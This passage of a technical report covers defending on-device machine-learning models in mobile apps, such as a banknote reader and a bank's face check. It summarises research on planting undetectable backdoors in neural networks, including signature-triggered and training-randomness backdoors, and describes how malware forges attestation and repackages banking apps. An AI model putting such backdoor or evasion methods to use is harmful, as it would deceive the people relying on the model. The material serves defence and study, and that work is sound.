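The most discouraging recent result is in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, made small changes to some of the weights in the last layers, and hid those changes under random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of pictures with the trigger. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors could barely distinguish the altered models from clean ones. Across nine combinations of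 model and dataset, the detectors' average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is guessing.

The attack is less threatening to a phone app for two reasons. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and a developer who knows how accurate the model should be might notice the larger losses. The trigger is also a faint change to a digital picture, so, like BARWM's, it might be lost when the picture comes through a camera.

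A developer who finds a backdoor should replace the model instead of trying to repair it. NCSC New Zealand lists pruning, compression and further training as ways to disrupt malicious changes. But Reese and colleagues conclude that the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved, and Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor only in some cases.

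### Testing the converted file

Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's scores. Training frameworks compute them automatically, but an ordinary .tflite file contains only what an engine needs to turn a picture into scores. Rounding in an 8-bit model is also a problem, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and occasionally makes a value jump, which gives the search no direction to follow.

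The developer still has the model from before conversion and can run the detector on that, but this would miss a backdoor that appears only after rounding. A better test is to rebuild a trainable model from the converted file, using the rounded weights *s*(*q* − *z*), and run the detector on the rebuilt model. The developer should check on a few hundred photographs that the rebuilt model and the engine give the same answers, because the engine also rounds its intermediate results and the rebuilt model may not. Few ready-made tools exist for any of this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on the security of on-device models and found that half of the defences deal with model theft.

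The developer can also give the original and converted models the same pictures and compare their answers. Comparing hashes doesn't work for this check because the hashes of the two models never match. It is enough, without any pictures, when two files should be identical, such as the model in the finished package and the saved reference copy.

Suppose the conversion tool has added a backdoor that misfires on a share *p* of ordinary pictures. The chance of seeing at least one misfire in *n* pictures is

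1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the added branch in MobileNetV2, the results in *DeepPayload* implied a *p* of about 1.7%, so about 180 pictures give a 95% chance of seeing a misfire. A more careful attacker is much harder to catch:

| Share of ordinary pictures that misfire | Pictures needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | about 180 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 63% |
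| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 10% |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

Rounding by itself also changes some answers, so a single disagreement proves little. Rounding errors mostly affect blurred or ambiguous pictures and produce various wrong answers, while an added branch that misfires always produces the same answer with complete confidence. If the original and converted models disagree on 12 photographs and the converted one labels all 12 as a fifty with complete confidence, the developer should stop the release.

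This comparison only finds changes made during conversion. If the model already had a backdoor when the developer received it, both versions will contain it and will usually fail on the same pictures. The developer then needs to compare the model with an independent one from a different source, trained on different data. NCSC New Zealand recommends this for higher-risk uses, though two independent models will disagree fairly often for reasons unrelated to tampering.

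### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The last row of the table describes a real possibility. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about it under different assumptions about what the tester can see.

The first result applies to every model, but it covers only testers who feed the model inputs and look at the answers. The attacker adds a part that treats some of the input as a message and the rest as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, this part overrides the model's answer. An attacker with the secret key can sign any picture by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of its colour values. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which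 are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

In practice, this backdoor is never triggered by accident, so comparing answers is useless for detecting it. But the construction does not hide the added part, so a developer who inspects the structure of the model file could still find it. The backdoor also works better with digital files than with stickers, since a camera would not reproduce the exact digits of a signature.

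The second result is stronger but narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can backdoor a model so that no efficient program can tell it from an honest one, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The result covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. The proof for the first assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for the second assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network of connections. MobileNet has dozens of trained layers, so neither proof covers it.

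Since then, researchers have extended the result to other models, each time with conditions that matter for an app:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a much wider range of networks. It depends on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use.
- Choudhary and colleagues give a proof for their attack on ordinary image classifiers, under an assumption similar to the one for ReLU networks. The proof compares the backdoored model with the original plus random noise. A developer who can obtain the original file does not have to solve that problem, because the hashes differ.
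- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor that even unlimited computing power could hardly detect. It makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which would be a serious flaw in a face check. But the network's first layer has to consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the usual phone models train theirs.

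Other work has looked for defences that do not depend on detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a program that adds numbers but gives a wrong result for 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. An attacker can't prepare wrong answers for random inputs. One round uses the program three times and can fail up to about 39% of the time, but if the user repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common result, errors become very rare. The paper proves similar guarantees for models whose correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple yes-or-no rules, but recognising a banknote in a photograph fits none of these categories.

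*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender can work out the rule behind the trigger by repeating the attacker's training. The defender needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used, but some must contain the trigger. This could help investigators who have collected marked banknotes after an attack. A developer vetting a new model has no such examples, and the proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

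These theorems concern models that somebody else trained. The banknote reader needs only a small model, so its developer can avoid the problem by training one from scratch on their own photographs, though this means collecting more of them and perhaps losing some accuracy. The bank probably can't collect enough faces and will have to buy its model. It could ask the supplier for proof that the training followed an agreed procedure, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof must also cover the random numbers, because an attacker may need to tamper only with those.

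## Tying the model to the app and checking it when it loads

By now the developer has a converted model that passed its tests and a hash of that file, but still has to make sure that users' phones run only this file. Most protections work well against an attacker who can reach the model file but not the app's code. They are much weaker against repackaging, because an attacker who repackages the app can also change the code that checks the model.

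### Keeping the signing key secret

An attacker who had the banknote reader's signing key could deliver a tampered model as an ordinary update to people who already have the genuine app.

Developers often publish these keys by accident. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub every month from April 2023 to August 2024. They collected 56,510 keystores, the password-protected files in which developers keep signing keys. For 82.5% of them, the same project contained the password in readable text. After removing duplicates, they had 5,673 keystores that anyone could open, containing 6,602 signing keys. The most common passwords included "android" and "123456".

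Most of these keys probably belong to practice projects. The researchers compared them with the signatures of 4,196 real apps and found matches for 278, of which 252 came preinstalled on phones. Twelve of the 13 keys behind the preinstalled apps were test keys that Google publishes with Android's source code and tells manufacturers not to use in released software. An app signed with one of these public keys is as easy to forge as one signed with a leaked key. The other 26 matching apps came from app stores and were mostly made by large Chinese companies such as Baidu. They were just over 1% of the roughly 2,000 popular store apps in the sample. The paper's figure of over 10 billion affected users is based on download counts, which is why it exceeds the world's population.

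To show that the leaks were usable, the researchers signed an altered version of Baidu's keyboard app with the leaked key, and a test phone accepted it as an update. Only one developer of the affected store apps had finished changing its key when the paper came out. Criminals have also used leaked keys. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) describes malware signed with ten platform certificates, which phone makers use to sign the core of Android. An app signed this way can get system privileges without asking the user.

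Meng and colleagues recommend a managed signing service such as Google's, which keeps the app signing key off the developer's computers. Someone who steals the upload key also needs access to the developer's store account. The developer then depends on Google and has to guard a separate key for copies published elsewhere. Managed signing does not help if an attacker has swapped the model on the build machine, because Google will sign the package that the developer's account uploads.

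### Checking the file before the engine loads it

The developer can store the hash of the approved model in the app's code. When the user opens the banknote reader, the app reads the model file into memory, hashes those bytes and compares the result with the stored hash. If the two match, the app passes the same bytes to the engine. It should not let the engine read the file from storage again, because another program could swap the file in between.

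The stored hash has to come from the reference copy kept outside the build machine, or a swapped model could get a matching hash.

The check also has to cover the small files the model depends on. If an attacker swaps "five" and "fifty" in the banknote reader's list of labels, the app misreads every five, but the model's hash stays the same. A language model's chat template needs the same protection if the app keeps it in a separate file.

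The check takes almost no time for small models. If a phone can read and hash 500 MB per second, checking a 14 MB image model takes about 0.03 seconds. A 2.6 GB language model would take over five seconds each time the app loads it, which users would notice. For a large file, the developer can instead divide it into blocks, store a hash for each, and have the app check each block as it is read.

This check detects a model swapped on the build machine, a file that another app has overwritten, and ordinary damage to the phone's storage. It does not detect changes in memory after loading, which malware like Keenadu could make, and it fails if the attacker can edit the app.

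### A signed manifest for models that arrive later

A hash in the app's code matches only one version of the model. If the bank wants to replace its face model without updating the whole app, it can publish a manifest, a short file that gives the current model's name, version number, size and hash. The bank signs the manifest with a private key that it uses for nothing else. The app contains the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not make them.

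Suppose the app has version 7 of the face model and the bank releases version 8:

1. The app downloads the manifest and verifies its signature.
2. It checks that the manifest is for the face model and that the version number is higher than 7.
3. It downloads the model into private storage and compares its hash with the one in the manifest.
4. It starts using the new model and records that it has reached version 8.
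5. It repeats the hash comparison every time it loads the model.

If the bank keeps the signing key off the download server, an attacker who breaks into that server can replace both files but cannot sign the new manifest. An encrypted connection alone would not give this protection, because it would deliver the attacker's file as securely as the bank's.

The version number stops an attacker from bringing back an old model, which still has a valid signature. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the bank can still return to the old weights by releasing them as version 9.

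An attacker who controls the connection can also keep sending the old manifest, so the app never receives notice of version 8. An expiry date in the manifest limits how long this works. The date suits the bank's app, which needs a connection anyway. In a banknote reader with downloaded models, an expired manifest should only block the installation of new files, because a blind user in a shop without a signal still needs the model already on the phone.

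The main drawback is that the bank has another key to protect. If the bank keeps it on the download server for convenience, someone who breaks into the server gets the key too. An attacker can also repackage the app with their own public key in place of the bank's, and the app will then accept the attacker's manifests.

### Checks against repackaging

An Android app can get its signing certificate from the operating system, compare it with the developer's certificate, and stop if they differ. Unlike a hash check on the model, this also detects changes to how the app processes input.

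A developer who mistakenly includes only one of a new app's three valid Google Play fingerprints will lock out some people who installed the real app.

The apps that withstood repackaging in *DeepPayload* faced only an automatic tool. ThreatFabric's *Hirudo*, published on 14 October 2026, describes attackers who altered particular banking apps by hand and used Android malware to replace the genuine apps with these copies. The malware recognised 42 financial apps, and its makers had prepared replacements for eight Indonesian ones. Victims first installed a working shopping or video app, which then offered them a fake update containing the malware.

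When Hirudo found one of the eight apps, it showed another fake update prompt, started to remove the genuine app and installed the altered copy. It had to remove the original because the copy had a different signature, made with one of the public test keys. ThreatFabric points out that the victim can still interrupt the process at this stage.

The bank's own code was almost unchanged in the copy that ThreatFabric examined. The attackers had added a component that runs inside the app and interferes with its security checks, including the signature check, which was still in the app but no longer returned a correct result.

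Hirudo steals passwords and controls phones remotely, but it is not known to have altered a model. It is still the closest real case to the repackaged bank app in this report, because criminals delivered working copies of real banking apps with their defences disabled. ThreatFabric saw thousands of stolen credential and device records in data from the attackers' server in August 2026. Those records cover the whole campaign, so they do not show how many people received an altered banking app.

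### Why local checks cannot settle the matter

A check inside an app is code that computes something and uses the result to determine whether the app continues. Someone who repackages the app controls all of its code, and can remove the check, change the value it compares against or change the answer it receives. Adding more code to guard the check does not solve this, because the attacker controls that code too.

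More checks take an attacker longer to find and remove. A developer can spread them through the app, write some in compiled native code, and change them with each release so that the attacker has to start again. This may be enough to protect an app that offers attackers little profit. For example, a thief with a few marked banknotes has less reason to spend a week tampering with a banknote-reading app than a gang has to spend a month on a bank's app.

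Companies such as Promon sell ready-made protection of this kind. Promon's page for Tkachenko's *AI security threat model*, a guide to 49 threats against AI in apps, also summarises the company's recent research. In October 2026 Promon reported that an independent researcher had found a way around its Android product and told the company before publishing, so that it could release a stronger version. That month it also reported that AI had begun to take over individual stages of attacks on apps, though it knew of no malicious campaign in which an AI agent had carried out the whole attack. If AI makes apps easier to take apart, a local check will delay attackers for less time than it used to.

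### Encryption and obfuscation

Many published defences aim to keep the model secret. Tsiatsikas and colleagues give 71 as the number of papers in their May 2026 review, which seems to include ten earlier surveys. The analysis itself covers 61 studies, 17 about attacks and 44 about defences:

| Subject | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of models and other intellectual property | 4 of 17 (24%) | 27 of 44 (61%) |
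| Integrity, including tampering | 2 of 17 (12%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |
| Inputs designed to fool a model | 6 of 17 (35%) | None |

Half of the defences deal with theft according to the review's abstract, and two thirds according to its conclusion, but its count is 27 out of 44 (61%). The two integrity attacks are the added branch in *DeepPayload* and the altered input processing in *Beyond the Model*.

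The count of three integrity defences probably understates how many could help against tampering. The review's detailed tables list seven defences that address tampering, some of which the summary apparently counts under theft or privacy. But two of the three integrity defences are for microcontrollers, the very small computers in devices such as sensors, so a phone developer has few tested designs to choose from.

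Authenticated encryption hides the model and also reveals changes to it. It adds a check value that nobody can compute without the key, so decryption fails if someone alters the encrypted file. This does not help when the key is in the app, where an attacker can find it. The bank could keep the key on its server and release it only to a genuine app. That would make its face model harder to steal, but an attacker could still repackage the app to load their own model instead of the encrypted one.

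Obfuscation makes a model harder to understand without changing its answers. One method in the review renames the layers, hides the weights inside the program and disguises the structure, which makes the app larger. Another converts the model into program code and removes the model file. Automatic tools that expect an ordinary .tflite file then fail, so obfuscation can stop an attacker who wants to alter hundreds of apps at once.

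Obfuscation gives less protection against someone who studies one app. In one experiment in the review, researchers identified a model's structure from how long its operations took on a phone's graphics chip, with 97.2% accuracy even after the operations had been renamed. Obfuscation also prevents assessors from inspecting the model's layers for an added branch, so a developer who obfuscates a model should give them the original and a way to confirm that the shipped version came from it.

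MMGuard, another defence in the review, ties the model to the app more directly. It gives the model an extra input for information about the developer's signature, so that the model works properly only inside the developer's app and is harder to reuse in an altered copy. But an app's certificate is public, so an attacker who understands the scheme could probably feed the genuine one to the model. MMGuard also has no effect on a copy of the app that uses a completely different model.

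### A trusted execution environment

Even a hidden model has to be readable in memory while it runs, but a trusted execution environment can protect it there. Many phones with Arm processors have one called TrustZone, which divides the hardware into a normal part for Android and its apps and a secure part for a few small trusted programs. Software in the normal part cannot read or change the secure part's memory, even if it has taken over the operating system.

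Language models are difficult to run there because of their size. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the delays with Llama-3-8B, which takes up about 8 GB with 8-bit weights. Reserving that much secure memory permanently would leave too little for other apps. Setting it aside only when needed, then loading and decrypting the model, delayed the first word by 11.6 seconds. This simple version also had no access to the AI chip, so the main processor took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (pieces of words).

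TZ-LLM reduces the delay by loading and decrypting a language model's later layers while the early ones are already running, which is possible because the model uses its layers in a fixed order. It also lets the normal and secure parts of the phone share the AI chip. The chip's full control software, about 60,000 lines of code, stays in the normal part, while the secure part gets only about 1,000 lines, enough to run its own calculations safely.

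| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to the first word | Speed of writing after that |
|---|---|---|
| A simple version inside TrustZone | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| The same model outside TrustZone | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

These are averages for different models and tests. If the first word normally took two seconds, TrustZone would add between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds, which most users would accept. The researchers used a development board that didn't run Android, so the added delay may differ on an ordinary phone.

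TZ-LLM is designed to prevent theft. The same isolation would also stop malware from changing the weights in memory, which a check at loading cannot do. But the trusted program would still have to verify the model file before using it, and an app could still send that program a badly rotated picture or change its answer afterwards. A repackaged app does not have to use the trusted program. Phone makers control which programs run in TrustZone, so most app developers cannot install their own.

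The bank can use the phone's built-in face or fingerprint check, which typically relies on such protected hardware. After a match, the hardware can use a secret key to sign a message to the bank. The signature shows that the person matches a face or finger registered on that phone, but not that they are the account holder, so the bank has to verify the customer separately when it first links a phone to an account.

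### Attestation to a server

A server is outside the attacker's control, so it can refuse requests from an altered app. To do this, it needs evidence about the app that the app cannot forge. Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest provide such evidence in different ways.

Suppose a customer with an Android phone wants to pay someone 400 euros. With Play Integrity, the exchange can work like this:

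1. The bank's server sends the app a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The app computes a hash of that number and the payment details.
3. The app gives the hash to Google Play's software on the phone and asks for an integrity token.
4. Google evaluates the app and the phone, and returns an encrypted token that includes the hash.
5. The app sends the token to the bank's server with the payment request.
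6. The server has Google decrypt and verify the token, and receives the verdict.
7. The server computes the hash again from the request. If it matches and the verdict is good enough, the payment goes ahead.

The verdict shows whether Google Play recognises the app's version and certificate, whether the phone appears to be a genuine Android device in good condition, and whether the user's account got the app from Google Play. A repackaged bank app has the wrong certificate, so Google Play does not recognise it. The hash stops an attacker from attaching a token for a 4-euro payment to a request for 400 euros.

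App Attest begins with a registration, which produces a key for later requests:

1. The app asks the iPhone to create a pair of keys. The private key stays in the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the chip, where the app can use it but not read it.
2. The bank's server sends the app a random challenge.
3. The app asks Apple to certify the new key and includes a hash of the challenge.
4. Apple returns a signed statement that links the key to the identity of the app and its developer.
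5. The server checks Apple's signature, the challenge and the app's identity, then stores the public key.
6. For each important request after that, the server sends a new challenge, and the app uses the private key to sign it together with the request.
7. The server verifies the signature and checks that a counter has increased, so that nobody can reuse an old message.

An attacker who repackages the iPhone app has to sign it with another developer's certificate, which changes the app's identity in Apple's App Attest statement. But App Attest cannot reliably detect a compromised operating system, so an altered app on a jailbroken phone might still present the original identity.

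Neither service tests whether the model gives correct answers, and neither covers a model that the app downloads later. But they make the app's own checks more useful. If the server has good evidence that the bank's original code is running, it also has evidence that the code will verify the manifest and reject a model with the wrong hash.

### When the attestation key leaks

Attestation depends on secret keys of its own. Besides Play Integrity, Android offers key attestation, in which the phone's secure hardware signs a statement that a server can check directly. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that manufacturers load the necessary keys and certificates into phones as a package called a keybox. Someone with a leaked keybox can sign false statements that appear to come from genuine hardware.

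Promon reported in November 2026 that its researchers had found the Hirudo malware and a leaked keybox while tracking apps that use Promon's protection, and that it had told Google about the leak. According to Talsec's *[Alert] Hirudo*, the malware used a leaked key to forge key attestation, but the certificates were already on Google's revocation list. A server that checked the list would have rejected the forgery. A-SIT Plus notes that servers are expected to make this check, and its own verification software does so by default.

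Talsec also reports that the altered apps sent their Play Integrity requests to the attackers' server, which returned a forged verdict. This can fool an app that checks the verdict itself, but it should not fool a bank's server that has Google decrypt the token and then compares the hash with the request.

A newly leaked key is more dangerous because it is not on the list yet. Licel (2026) reported in August that leaked keyboxes were passing both Play Integrity and key attestation, and that criminals were using them to defeat identity checks. The company says it detects misused keyboxes an average of two months before Google revokes them. Promon, Talsec and Licel all sell protection against these attacks, so their views on how badly a bank needs more of it deserve some caution. But the revocation list itself is evidence that such leaks happen, and a bank should treat a good verdict as strong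 evidence but not as proof.

### What the bank can do and the banknote reader cannot

The fraudster described earlier has a customer's password and an altered bank app that accepts every face. The app sends the server a login request and reports that the face matched. The server requests attestation, finds that the app is not the bank's, and refuses access. If the fraudster switches to the genuine app, attestation succeeds, but that app runs the original face model, which should reject the fraudster's face. To get in, the fraudster would have to defeat the attestation or fool the original model, both of which are harder than editing the app.

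The bank has to decide what to do about customers who fail the check for innocent reasons, such as using an old phone, a phone without Google's services or an alternative version of Android. It could let these customers see their balance but ask for another form of identification before they pay someone new. It should apply the same rule when the attestation service is unavailable, or an attacker could avoid the check by blocking the connection to the service.

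Attestation protects the bank only from requests sent by altered apps. Malware that controls the customer's phone may still monitor the genuine app or trick the customer into approving a payment, so the bank also needs its usual fraud checks.

The offline banknote reader has no accounts and does not rely on a server, so an altered copy can announce a five as a fifty without needing anything from the developer. The developer could add a server that checks attestation whenever the phone is online, but an attacker would remove that step from the altered copy. Supplying the model only to genuine apps would not help either, because the attacker already has a model.

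The safety of the banknote reader's users therefore depends on where they got the app. The developer should put a link to the official store page on the app's website, and give the same link to organisations that help blind people set up their phones. The developer should never ask users to delete the app and install another copy from a message or an unfamiliar website, because that is what a repackager needs them to do. A check at loading is still worthwhile, because it takes little work and not every attacker can change the app's code.

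### Which protection to use against which kind of tampering

| Kind of tampering | Most useful protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model swapped on the build machine | A hash from a reference copy kept elsewhere | The attacker also changes the stored hash or the code that checks it |
| Forged update signed with a stolen key | Managed signing, or a well-protected key | Someone takes over the developer's store account |
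| Repackaged app with a different model | Attestation to a server, with local checks to raise the cost | An offline app has no server to refuse it |
| Altered input processing around the original model | Signature checks and attestation, which cover the app's code | A hash of the model shows no change, and a repackager can remove local checks |
| Changed label list or chat template | A check at loading that covers these files too | The developer checks only the model file |
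| Replaced model download | A signed manifest | The attacker obtains the manifest's signing key |
| Old model put back | A rule against lower version numbers | Someone with full control of the phone resets the recorded version |
| Model file overwritten by another app | Private storage and a check at every load | Malware with system privileges gets around both |
| Model changed in memory | A trusted execution environment, or attestation of the phone's condition | Few developers can use the first, and leaked keys can defeat the second |
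| Backdoor in the model before signing | None of these protections; the developer has to vet the model | Every check confirms that the backdoored model is the approved one |

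## How stores and platforms keep tampered apps out

The offline banknote reader has no server that can reject an altered copy, so its users depend on the companies that run the app stores and the phone's operating system. These companies can stop a tampered app at four points.

| Gate | Android | iOS | What an attacker with an altered banknote reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | An account with the store, and from 2026 registration with Google for apps from elsewhere too | A paid Apple developer account | An account, in their own name or somebody else's |
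| Review before publication | Each store reviews the apps it carries | App Review for the App Store, notarization for other marketplaces | An app that works while the reviewer is using it |
| Scanning on the phone | Google Play Protect | No close counterpart, though Apple can revoke a developer's certificate | Code that looks harmless |
| Installs from elsewhere | Allowed, with warnings and soon a delay for unregistered apps | Allowed in a few regions, and only with Apple's signature | A victim willing to follow the extra steps |

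### The gates on Android

To publish on Google Play, a developer opens an account, pays $25 and proves their identity. Google then reviews the app with automated tools and human reviewers.

Android tells apps apart by their package name, an identifier that the developer chooses. Google Play won't accept a second app under the genuine banknote reader's package name, so an attacker has to give the altered copy a new one. The new name helps the attacker because Android installs the copy as a separate app beside the genuine one, without the signature check it applies to updates. The reviewer may notice that the copy resembles an existing app, but will find that it reads ordinary notes correctly.

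Play Protect scans the apps on a phone, including sideloaded ones. Since 2023 it has been able to send details of an unfamiliar app to Google for a closer analysis of its code. In many countries it also blocks some sideloaded apps that request permissions fraudsters often use, such as reading text messages or using Accessibility Services. The altered banknote reader needs only camera permission, so this rule would not stop it.

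### The gates on iPhones

Apple checks the identity of everyone who joins its developer programme and reviews every app in the App Store. It has also had to allow alternative marketplaces in the European Union since 2024 and in Japan since late 2025. Apps in these marketplaces skip the full App Review but still need notarization, a narrower review done partly by automated checks and partly by people.

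In notarization, Apple checks that the app does what its developer claims, runs without serious faults and contains no known malware. Apple does not apply the App Store's wider rules on content and business. It then signs the app, and iPhones will not install a marketplace app without that signature. The check on the developer's claims could catch a copy that poses as another developer's banknote reader, but it would catch the backdoor only if the reviewer happened to test a note with the sticker that triggers it.

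Apple also forbids apps from downloading code that changes what they do. But a model file is data, so an app can still download a new one after review. The model the reviewer tests may therefore not be the one the app uses a month later.

### What the official figures count

Google reported that in 2025 it kept 1.75 million policy-violating apps off Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Violations can include misleading descriptions and careless handling of personal data, so the 1.75 million figure is not a count of malware. Outside Google Play, Play Protect identified 27 million new malicious apps that year. Criminals often release many slightly different versions of one program, so the number of distinct threats is probably far lower. Google also reported blocking 266 million attempts to install risky apps, but one phone can account for several.

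Apple reviewed about 7.7 million app submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.9 million, roughly a quarter. These figures count an app again each time its developer fixes a fault and resubmits it.

Neither Apple nor Google publishes a separate figure for apps with tampered models. A count of blocked apps also doesn't measure how many harmful apps got through, as those carrying the SparkCat malware did in both stores.

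### How Google's developer verification works

Until 2026, developers could distribute Android apps outside the large stores without identifying themselves. Google is now ending this for certified devices, the phones and tablets that ship with Google's services. These make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to F-Droid, a catalogue of free software, as cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

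Verification links a person or organisation to an app's package name and signing key. According to TechRepublic's *Google Confirms Timeline for Android Developer Verification* (2026), developers have to supply a legal name, an address, an email address, a phone number and in some cases a government identity document. Organisations also need a business number and a verified website. To prove an app is theirs, developers submit a package signed with their private key. A background service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered the app the user wants to install.

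Most developers on Google Play have little to do, because Google registers 99% of the apps there automatically, according to Google's *Android developer verification*. Those who publish only outside Google Play open a new kind of account for $25. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without an identity check, but can share their apps with only a limited number of devices. Google raised that limit from 20 devices to 50, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

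Google does not examine the app when it verifies a developer's identity. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares this verification to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening.

People who want an unregistered app can still install it through what Google calls the advanced flow. Android Authority describes the steps as they were at the launch in August 2026:

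1. The user opens the phone's developer options and turns on a setting that allows apps from unverified developers.
2. They unlock the phone again to prove that it is theirs.
3. They confirm that nobody is pressuring them.
4. They restart the phone and wait 24 hours.
5. They return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The restart is meant to cut off a scammer who is on a call with the victim or watching the screen remotely (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). The day's wait gives the victim time to think or ask for help. The phone still shows a warning before each unregistered app is installed, but the user can install it anyway.

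The delay does not apply to apps installed from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers. Organisations that manage their employees' phones can also distribute unregistered apps through their own store.

According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a phone will not update an unregistered app while the advanced flow setting is off, unless the update comes from a computer. Someone who relies on such an app therefore has a reason to leave the setting on indefinitely, which also lets them install any other unregistered app after only a warning.

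### The first two months

The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Google (2026), it covers Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion.

Google's more recent FAQ answers limit the September rule to apps from the seven stores, though one of its help pages still describes the rule as covering any app installed on a certified device in the four countries. Apps from other stores, and apps that users sideload directly, do not need registration yet. The Hirudo gang spread its altered Indonesian banking apps through fake updates from outside the stores, so the rule in force in Indonesia does not cover apps spread this way.

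Google's app verification rule has apparently caused no major problems so far, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). But the first phase was an easy test, because the participating stores already knew most of their developers. Google seems to have published no count of the harmful apps stopped by the rule, so it is too early to tell whether the rule works.

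In January 2027, Google will extend the rule to every country. The rule will apply first to the same seven stores, then over several months to every source of apps, including direct downloads and catalogues of open-source software. According to Pogorelec, registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. This figure mostly reflects popular apps, so many small ones could still be unregistered. In June, Google described its coverage of installs from outside Google Play only as "a large majority".

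### The case against verification

F-Droid has the most to lose from Google's registration rule. It distributes free software, much of it written by volunteers, and normally builds the apps itself from source code that anyone can read. It considers the developer's real identity irrelevant. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the project cannot register other people's apps as its own or force volunteers to register with Google. It expects the rule to end F-Droid and similar catalogues in their present form.

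The second objection is that some developers have good reasons not to give their names to a large American company, for example if their app helps users avoid censorship. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) calls the requirement an invasion of privacy that also endangers developers. A promise to handle the data carefully may not reassure developers who are safe only if nobody collects it.

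The broadest objection to mandatory developer registration is the power it gives Google. More than 40 organisations signed an open letter to Google in February 2026. CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* names the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Free Software Foundation, the Tor Project and Proton among them. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* quotes their argument that Google is extending its "gatekeeping authority beyond its own marketplace". As keeper of the only register, Google could refuse or delete an entry, and the app would then disappear from normal use everywhere, including competing stores.

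EFF adds that Google will learn what apps people are developing and how they distribute them. Google announced the plan while fighting a court order requiring it to stop punishing developers who use competing stores, and EFF fears that registration could become a new way to protect Google's monopoly. The campaign Keep Android Open argues that buyers chose Android phones on the understanding that they could run any software on them, and that it is unfair for an update to change that.

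Political restrictions can also keep developers from registering. American law prohibits Google from doing business with people in sanctioned countries, so developers there cannot verify themselves. Google will not run the checks on phones inside comprehensively sanctioned countries, but developers there lose the normal route to users everywhere else. *Russia is preparing for a possible restriction that Google has not announced* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows that the Russian government already takes the possibility of wider exclusions seriously.

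### Google's reply

Google's main argument for requiring a real identity behind each app is that it slows repeat offenders. When Google removes a malicious app, the people behind it can upload another under a new name within hours. Finding a new identity each time would be slower and more expensive than changing the app's name and icon. When it announced the plan in August 2025, Google reported finding over 50 times more malware in apps sideloaded from the internet than in apps on Google Play. SparkCat shows that review misses some malware, but a check can be worth having even if some attackers get past it.

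The second part of the reply concerns the victims. In a typical scam, someone phones the victim, claims that their savings are in danger and talks them through each warning on the screen. Forsythe cites a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. These figures cover all scams, so they don't measure the harm from sideloaded apps. Google considers one more warning insufficient, probably because a caller can talk a frightened person past it in seconds. The caller would have to keep up the pressure for a day to get past the waiting period.

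Google also denies that it is closing Android. Verified developers can distribute their apps through any store or their own website. A developer who wants to stay anonymous can use a limited account, or rely on users who have turned on the advanced flow. Google says it collects no information about what an app contains or does, so it is not approving the software.

The advanced flow is a real concession, since people will still be able to run the apps they like, despite claims to the contrary. Many enthusiasts remain unhappy with it. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports an Android Authority poll in which 82% called the approach overkill or said that it makes Android less open, though the site's readers are not typical phone users. The flow helps F-Droid less, because the catalogue will lose many new users if each of them has to change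 a setting and wait a day.

It also doesn't answer the objection about Google's power, because Google would still keep the register and could later tighten the rules or remove the advanced flow. Whether that risk is worth taking depends largely on how much fraud the rule prevents, which only Google can measure.

### What verification changes for a tampered model

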